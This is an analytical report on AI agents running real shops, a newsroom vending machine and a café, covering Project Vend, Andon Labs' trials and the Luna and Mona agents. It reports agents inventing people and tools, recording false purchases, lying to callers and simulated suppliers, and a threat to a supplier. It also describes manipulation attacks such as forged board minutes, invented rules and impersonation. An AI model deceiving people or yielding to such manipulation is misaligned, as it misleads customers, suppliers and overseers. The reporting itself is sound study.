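An agent can already run a very small shop if people do the physical work. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of one in its San Francisco office, and Andon Labs restocked the shop and charged the agent by the hour. The first phase lasted from 13 March to 17 April, according to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026). Unlike the agents in the simulated markets, this one had real customers, and many of them tried to trick it for fun.

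### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat system. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but Andon Labs answered in their place without telling the agent. The customers and goods were real, but Claudius never had to bargain with an independent supplier.

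Claudius did some of the work well. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It followed a suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order, and it refused orders for sensitive goods and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

Claudius was much worse at charging enough. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

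Anthropic employees talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes and giving away goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers, so almost everyone could get the lower price. An item that cost the shop $2.40 and normally sold for $3 would bring in $2.25 with the discount, a loss of 15 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

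A person can see what is wrong with that discount in seconds. Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, so the time a person needs to make a decision poorly predicted whether this agent would get it right.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee said that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign its contract. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

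Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It recorded a fictitious meeting in which security staff explained that someone had modified it as a joke, and it went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode, but says the set-up gave the agent some false information, such as that its Slack messages were emails. A supplier might stop delivering after receiving a threat over an imaginary colleague, even if office workers can laugh at such a message.

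### New tools and an AI chief executive

The December follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person had to check each purchase.

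Anthropic says that making Claudius follow set procedures was one of the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before it answered. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls, many of which sold at a decent profit. Some tungsten cubes made money too, especially after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

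The shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. The shop still sold hats with its own brand name at a 50% loss.

Anthropic also put Claudius under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Seymour Cash's arithmetic wasn't always reliable. In one message it said the shop was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 revenue target, but the sales figure in the same message implies a gap of $12,350.80.

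After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. The fall in discounts therefore doesn't show that the shop gave away less overall. The table applies the reported changes to an invented week.

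| Concession | Before | After | Value of each | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 50 | 10 | $2 | $100 | $20 |
| Free items | 10 | 5 | $5 | $50 | $25 |
| Refunds | 5 | 15 | $10 | $50 | $150 |
| Store credits | 5 | 10 | $10 | $50 | $100 |
| **Total** | | | | **$250** | **$295** |

In this example, the shop gives away more than before despite the 80% fall in discounts. With more discounts or smaller refunds, it would give away less. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

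### Contracts, wages and a false election

Claudius had become much better at finding goods, setting profitable prices and completing sales in ordinary, good-faith trade. But it was still easy to talk into bad decisions when a customer proposed something outside that routine.

One employee suggested agreeing now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would not sell the onions itself. The employee would buy them directly, and the two sides would settle the difference between the fixed price and the market price. If the market price in January had been 80 cents, the shop would have owed the employee $60, and at 50 cents it would have received $60. The terms included no charge for the risk the shop was taking.

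The Onion Futures Act of 1958 banned such contracts in the United States. Neither agent noticed this, and Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee told them about the law. Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know this law either, but they might have questioned whether a snack shop should bet on onion prices.

Claudius also handled theft and staffing badly. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand the money, though it had no way to identify them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee objected that it had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the chief executive would have to approve the job anyway.

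The chief executive's position wasn't secure either. While employees were voting on its name, one of them claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius accepted the claim. After someone asked to change the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's team had to step in and give the post to Cash.

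Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar weaknesses across seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. One agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck and sold $50 store credits for $1 each. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, then persuaded the agent to let him pay the $1,000 with the credit he was buying. After a further $13 of orders, he had $48,987 of credit and had paid nothing. The agent later put the promotion's costs at about $493,000 and its revenue at $40. When a customer questioned the finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

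In another case, pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The company placed no order because a person had to approve purchases. People also stopped the onion contract, the illegal wage and the false chief executive. A shop without attentive colleagues nearby would have to pay people to supervise the agent or accept the losses.

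### The Wall Street Journal trial

In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal agreed to host a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked it, describes the trial in an article republished by To Vima. The first version of Claudius, the agent running the machine, used Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules when only a handful of people were in its Slack channel, before nearly 70 journalists joined.

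The investigative reporter Katherine Long exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then invented a company rule and told Claudius that it had to stop charging to comply, so it made everything free. In the same period it also agreed to buy several bottles of wine, a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, all of which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

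Globes' Hebrew version of the article, *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, gives the starting budget as $1,000. At first a person had to approve every order, but later Claudius could spend up to $80 per purchase without approval. A PlayStation costs several times that, so someone presumably approved it, and human approval protects a shop only if the person giving it wants the shop to succeed.

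After a week, Anthropic switched the newsroom to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Long then claimed, with a document as evidence, that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's employees. She added forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Cash's powers and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed these on to Cash, which accepted the decision after some discussion. Everything became free again, and the business was bankrupt by the end of the trial.

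The second version may have been harder to fool, since Long needed forged papers where Barry had needed only a false claim. But Long had also spent the first week learning how to manipulate Claudius. One newsroom and a few successful attacks are too little evidence to show how much its resistance improved.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, had filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that this Claude had fewer guardrails than the version the company sells. The ordinary version might have held out longer. But an agent that runs a shop for months would normally fill its context window.

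### Why the agents gave way

Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful caused many of the problems, because it led the models to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Most of the mistakes did favour the customer. Andon Labs found the same tendency in all its agents, including some that ran on OpenAI's models. One using GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and kept adding details when an employee questioned it. Another, using gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team with four named members. Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it found involved making something up to please a customer. Reminding an agent of its profit goal could help it return to pursuing that goal.

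Helpfulness doesn't explain every mistake. In the first phase, a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, so accepting would have pleased the customer and earned $85. Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Newer models can also be ruthless in a simulated shop. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in Vending-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and then charged $2.14. This suggests that helpfulness training doesn't make a model soft in every setting, though it may still do so with people. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson says in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that models behave very differently in real life. A direct test would compare two versions of one model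 that differ only in helpfulness training. Anthropic did not train a model for shopkeeping in either phase.

Missing tools better explain some of the losses. An agent that can't see what it paid for a cube may easily sell it too cheaply, and showing it the cost is a simple fix. The MacBook trick worked because Slack gave the agent only a person's name, so no model, however capable, could have told the impostor from the employee.

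Yet a manager and a newer model weren't enough on their own. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had tried six models in its seven machines, made more than $14,000 in sales and given one deployment an AI chief executive. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, and its own shops began making steady profits in October. The new model may explain those profits, but Anthropic kept changing the scaffold throughout and writes that there was no clean break between the phases.

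The customers changed as well. Anthropic acknowledges that its employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, although some moved on to other tricks. An 80% fall in discounts could mean that employees asked just as often and Claudius granted a fifth as large a share of requests, or that they asked 60% less often and Claudius granted half as large a share. The newer version still ended up giving everything away in the newsroom, where the customers were fresh, which is some reason to think that fatigue helped reduce discounts in the office.

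There was no control group to separate these causes. To separate them, Anthropic would have had to run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, among customers equally eager to trick them. The newsroom trial had the same customers for both versions, but it changed the model and added the chief executive at the same time.

### Pranksters and fraudsters

Andon Labs reports that people at every site usually tried to fool its agents several times a day, and accepts that this makes the tests less realistic. Most customers of an ordinary shop just want to buy a drink. In an office where fewer people tried to fool it, the second version of Claudius might have made a steady profit with much less supervision.

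In Latent Space's *Reality*, Petersson explains that the founders of Andon Labs chose an office partly because they expected people to vandalise a machine in a public place. The agent therefore avoided some of the behaviour a street shop has to deal with. The office workers also helped it by warning it about the onion law, the minimum wage and the staff discount, and by being open about their tricks, which a fraudster would have hidden.

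People who attack for money also choose different targets. At a minute per message, Long's 140 messages would have taken more than two hours, worth about $47 at $20 an hour. Someone attacking for money would spend that time to get a PlayStation, but not a few free snacks. The pranksters therefore attacked more often than most customers would, but did less damage with each success than a thief might have.

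Laboratory results on manipulation varied widely with the attacker's tactic, so a shop with prankster customers can show that a tactic works but not how often agents typically fail. Forged board papers fooled an agent that had a current model, a manager and better tools, and a fraudster could use similar papers to redirect a payment.

### Newer agents

Petersson says the shop at Anthropic later did so well that it became boring. In June 2026 he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). This fits the profits Anthropic reported from late 2025. But Petersson's company builds such agents, and no human ran the same shop for comparison.

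Andon Labs has not repeated the office trial with newer models. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reported in April 2026 that the company saw no need to, because models did so well in its simulation. "Running vending machines is too easy for them now," its researchers said, and they moved on to a shop on a San Francisco street. The simulation doesn't include 70 journalists trying to get a free PlayStation, so it can't show whether a newer model would have coped with the newsroom.

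The closest thing to a repeat was a short trial at Fortune magazine. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for attendees, and about 25 editors and reporters tried to make it fail. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana. One editor tried to make a request look official by having Claude write a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. Vendo rejected that request too.

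This may not be progress since the forged board papers, because the two tests differ. The Fortune staff asked for goods that a model may refuse no matter who signs the letter, and even the first Claudius had refused orders for sensitive items. The journalists used their forged papers only to ask for free snacks. The comparison would have been fairer if the Fortune staff had forged a letter asking Vendo to send ordinary supplies to the wrong address.

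Vendo had more trouble with the volume of honest requests. Dozens arrived at once, and it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. Lichtenberg writes that it ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson says that an agent does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things at once. A false purchase record can leave a shelf empty for days, because the agent has no reason to order an item already recorded as bought.

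## Agents as managers of human workers and suppliers

An agent that hires people to stack shelves doesn't need robots, but it has to find those people, schedule them and notice when they don't show up. Andon Labs, which ran the office vending machines, has tested this since spring 2026 in two businesses open to the public, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. The company gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

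### Contractors and interviews

In a launch post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs explained that robots weren't ready for the physical work, so gig workers built the shop and employees run it. Luna looked for painters and contractors on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to BZH Life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Luna also arranged rubbish collection and the installation of a security system. These jobs are fairly easy to manage from a distance because they end on a known day and a photograph shows whether the wall is painted.

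Hiring employees is harder, since the agent has to predict how someone will behave for months. Luna advertised on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It rejected physics and computer science students who had no retail experience. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one remarked on the missing video, Luna answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" A system error also led it to try to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

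Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires (2026) counts three hires, one of them part-time, before the first dismissal. The interviews took at most five hours in total. One of the three hires turned out badly, but three hires are too few to show whether Luna chooses staff worse than a person would.

### Rotas, candles and tea

Luna failed to arrange staff for the shop's opening, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. It also scheduled too few people for busy weekends and changed the rota only after a discussion with the team. A current model can draw up a rota in seconds when asked. Checking unprompted that the shop will have staff is a different skill, which a test that begins with a written task doesn't measure.

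Luna had a similar problem with its stock. Resident (2026) reports that it kept reordering candles and that some goods had no price tags. A New York Times reporter quoted by The Retail Owners Institute found empty front windows, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in all shapes and smells. Luna may have lost track of its earlier orders or overestimated local demand for candles, and a stock list would correct only the first mistake.

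It also made false claims to callers, including one about ordering tea. A curious caller isn't harmed by this, but a supplier who hears that an order is on its way, or an employee who hears that someone is coming to relieve him, may act on the false information.

In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. It asks the "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and agreed to sell art on consignment, paying the artist only after a sale. Consignment was a sensible choice for a shop with few customers, because unsold art takes up wall space but costs the shop no money.

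### How Luna came to dismiss a worker

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* points out that software had dismissed people before, especially gig workers. The new part is that a language model was acting as the manager.

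Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone, according to TechFeed. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. An employee who is late for 17 of 23 shifts would, on average, reach three late arrivals in about four shifts.

Luna tolerated the lateness, formally recording only six of the 17 late arrivals. In messages quoted in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human*, the employee promised to arrive at 10:45 and Luna replied that the first hour was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday when nobody else was working, the shop opened 68 minutes late. The rule counted only unexcused lateness and Luna kept excusing it, so the employee may never have broken the rule as written.

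Andon Labs says the handbook had dropped out of Luna's limited working memory, and the company eventually asked Luna to search for it. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, on the grounds that there was no formal step on file. The Andon Labs manager then told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place, and asked it to think about whether the shop was the right place for this worker. Luna recommended parting ways only after that. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, admitted that the manager's question was leading, according to Profile. Luna thought it best to break the news in a conversation, so a person had to do it.

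Forgetting the handbook therefore explains the delay better than the dismissal. When Luna had its own rules in view, it chose a mild step that was reasonable given what it knew, but it had no record of what people had told the employee in person. Stan writes that Luna had given progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, which is hard to reconcile with a log that shows no formal step. Perhaps people gave those warnings in person.

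Andon Labs replayed the scenario with seven leading models and says that most would have done the same. If the replay kept the leading question, the agreement may show only that models follow a hint from a superior. A more informative test would start from the first late shift and give no reminder, or ask whether the worker deserved another chance and count how many models changed their decision.

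Luna was strict at times. When the employee sent a message about heading out during a shift, Luna told them to stop and turn around, then reported that the door camera showed an open shop with nobody in it. That message needed an immediate answer, whereas the lateness built up over weeks. Each instance looked harmless, and Luna received no message when the count reached three.

The mistake recurred in July, when Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee said they would be half an hour late, then opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the incident as no issue.

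### The Stockholm café

The café opened in mid-April with an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini. Mona turned the lease into a prioritized list of tasks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, including registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit by its deadline. An Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) adds that Mona set up electricity and internet contracts, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It advertised for baristas, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

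This is an impressive amount of paperwork, and most of it resembles work that agents already do well. Each item has a form, a deadline, and an official or company that replies.

Buying food went worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

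The agent ordered eggs for a café that had no stove to boil them on. Avoiding this mistake doesn't take management experience, but it helps to have seen the kitchen. A list of the equipment would probably have prevented the order. The wholesaler had no reason to query it, since suppliers fill orders whether or not they make sense, and the baristas found out only when the eggs arrived.

PYMNTS also reports that Mona negotiated supplier contracts, but a signed contract doesn't show whether the price was good. In the company's vending-machine simulation, according to the same Associated Press report, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage. A real supplier, unlike a simulated one, might call the competitor, discover the lie, and be less willing to give the café credit later.

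### The accounts

| Date | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $100,000 | Over $21,000 |
| April | About $13,000 lost | Opens |
| Early May | | Under $5,000 left, after more than $5,700 in sales |
| August | $61,186 left, no profit yet | |

The shop's figures come from BZH Life and NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, which repeats TIME's reporting. The café's figures come from Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* and TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee*.

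In April, Luna expected to make a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders called that unlikely, and they were right. The account balance fell by $38,814 in five months, or about $7,800 a month, which is close to the rent. If the rent came out of this account, sales roughly covered the other expenses paid from it. At that rate, the money would run out in about eight months, with about two years left on the lease.

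Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Suppose it opens every day for eight hours with one attendant at $20 an hour. At $500 a day, it takes in $15,000 in a 30-day month. After $7,500 for rent and $4,800 for wages, $2,700 is left for stock, or 18% of sales. Books and gifts often cost a shop about half their retail price, and at that rate it would need sales of $820 a day to break even. Luna's figure makes sense if somebody else pays the wages or if the $500 is the margin on goods sold, but it looks too low as a sales target.

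Andon Labs attributes the shop's losses partly to soft management and limited business sense. An SFGate reporter had visited by September, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) carried the headline "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

The café's early figures are less informative, because much of the money was spent on setup. Business Today (2026) described the café as reportedly profitable within two weeks of opening. This doesn't strictly contradict the Associated Press's figures, since a café can earn more than its daily costs while its bank balance falls. But two weeks of curious visitors are a poor basis for judging the business either way.

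### What people still did

| Part of the work | The agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the shop, arranged services | Signed the shop's lease |
| Permits | Applied for the café's | Obtained the shop's |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed, chose | Became the legal employer |
| Pay | Scheduled shifts | Guaranteed wages, settled pay when Luna cancelled a shift |
| Daily work | Gave instructions through Slack | Served customers, restocked, took photographs |
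| Discipline | Wrote the rules, recommended dismissal | Prompted the review, approved it, told the worker |
| Oversight | Asked for help when stuck | Answered automatic alerts when Luna broke its instructions |

Luna's authority over the staff is limited because an AI agent isn't a legal person and can't employ anyone. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and promises that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Petersson says the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

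This limit need not delay an agent much, because a company can be the employer while the agent makes most of the decisions. If a human manager paid $50 an hour spent one hour a week reviewing them, the cost would be about $200 a month, which is very little compared with the rent. The cost would rise if the manager had to judge every case independently. According to Fortune (2025), a 2025 California bill would have required human oversight of promotion, demotion, discipline and firing. In Luna's case, the company that approved the dismissal had also asked the leading question, so its approval was hardly an independent check.

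The employer also carries the legal risk. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law review, discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over forty sued a software company after applying unsuccessfully more than 100 times through its screening system. The court let the claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action. The article adds that dismissal by an AI can lead to claims of wrongful termination. An agent that interviews for a thousand shops could repeat the same bias in all of them, whereas a biased human manager affects only the people who apply to one shop. In a report on the café carried by UNB, Emrah Karakaya of Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology warns that something like a food safety problem would also raise questions about responsibility.

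### Wages in place of robots

When an agent hires people for physical work, its own task becomes coordination. If a box needs lifting, the agent has to make sure that someone able to lift it is in the right place with the right instructions, and then find out whether it was lifted. The agent does this through messages and records, which ought to suit a language model, yet most of the errors above happened in this coordination.

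Staffing a shop costs an agent more than it costs many shopkeepers, because owners of small shops often work behind the counter themselves. An agent that hires one attendant for 240 hours a month at $20 an hour pays $4,800. An owner who covers half those hours pays $2,400 less, but gives up what they could have earned elsewhere.

The owner can also open the shop when nobody turns up. Suppose each employee misses one shift in 20, and the shop needs one person a day. An agent that schedules one person can expect 1.5 unstaffed days in a 30-day month. If it schedules two, and their absences are independent, it can expect less than one unstaffed day a year, but the second wage of $160 a day adds $4,800 a month to save about $750 in monthly sales. It would do better to keep a list of people willing to come at short notice, and to message them as soon as the camera shows a dark shop at opening time.

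### Working for an agent

The staff disagree about working for Luna. One told Pirate Wires, "It's the easiest job I've ever had," and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found the former colleague unreliable and strange. He worried more that the shop wasn't making money. Another worker, according to Profile, found the arrangement repellent, stayed because he needed the job and hoped that AI managers would not spread. But he agreed that Luna was lenient and that a person would probably have dismissed the latecomer sooner.

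Both men had stayed, but they had guaranteed pay from a company that was watching closely. Workers whose wages depended on the agent might be less tolerant of a manager that fails to schedule them.

A study described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) looks at people with more power to object. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate over whether to approve ClueBot, a program that detects vandalism on Wikipedia and can overrule a contributor's edit. At the time, it caught about 70% of problematic edits. Contributors objected to its authority, and the developers responded by refining its rules, limiting what it could do and creating formal ways to challenge it. Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who argue in public and can leave without losing wages. An employee alone in a shop has less leverage, and an Andon Market employee could appeal only to the people who had put Luna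 in charge.

### Founders and critics

Andon Labs describes its goal on Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Petersson expects AIs to create great economic value but to be "bottlenecked by physical labour", which would lead many people to work for them. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, also reports that he expects AIs to employ humans. According to Profile, however, he says developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that if such models are also allowed to fire people, people may not want to live in the resulting future. Newer models could therefore overcorrect Luna's leniency and become too harsh.

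Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup, and admits that his own article adds to that marketing. His suspicion is fair, because the company chooses which logs to publish and gains from attention, having announced that it is opening its platform to others. When sceptics on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that separated human decisions from the agent's, Luna's post gave a few examples instead.

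A publicity stunt can still produce evidence, and much of what Andon Labs has published is unflattering. A company that wanted only to impress people would probably not have disclosed what happened with the eggs, or that Luna needed a reminder before it acted. The publicity does distort the sales figures, because some visitors come to see the AI shop and would not have come just to buy something.

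### What one shop can show

Andon Market and the café show that agents can hire people, open a café with the necessary permits, and overlook a rule they wrote themselves. Like the office shop, they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. It's also unclear why Andon Market loses money, since a human owner paying the same rent might have lost as much in the first five months. Petersson's remark that a human boss would have acted much sooner is plausible but untested, because no human boss ran the shop. Luna's own handbook, which called for a warning at about the fourth shift, is a better standard than a guess about what a human manager would have done.

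A fair comparison would need several pairs of shops with the same budget on similar streets, with a human managing one shop in each pair, which would cost millions at this rent. Andon Labs could test the management decisions much more cheaply by sending the same sequence of messages, one shift at a time, to a few dozen experienced shop managers and recording when each issued a warning.

The founders plan to switch to better models as they come out. This makes the shop a better business experiment but makes it harder to measure the effect of a new model, since any improvement will also reflect the season, the fading publicity and whatever the staff have learned about handling Luna.

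Some of the errors look easy to fix, as the table suggests, and the first four need little from the model itself.

| Error | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| Forgetting the handbook | Keep it permanently among the agent's instructions |
| Missing a pattern of lateness | An automatic alert at the third late arrival |
| Nobody scheduled to open the shop | A program that compares the rota with opening hours |
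| Eggs without a stove, repeated candles | A list of equipment and a current stock record |
| False statements to callers | A more truthful model, or checks against the order records |
| Excusing every late arrival | Firmer instructions or different training |
| Goods that few people want | Unclear |

Andon Labs names poor memory as one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, and better memory should help with the top half of the list. It would not have changed the reply to the employee who came 91 minutes late, because Luna had the times and decided they didn't matter. The last row is the most serious for the business. Even with perfect attendance, the shop has to stock things that people on Union Street will buy, and Luna can only find out what those are by spending more of the $61,186.
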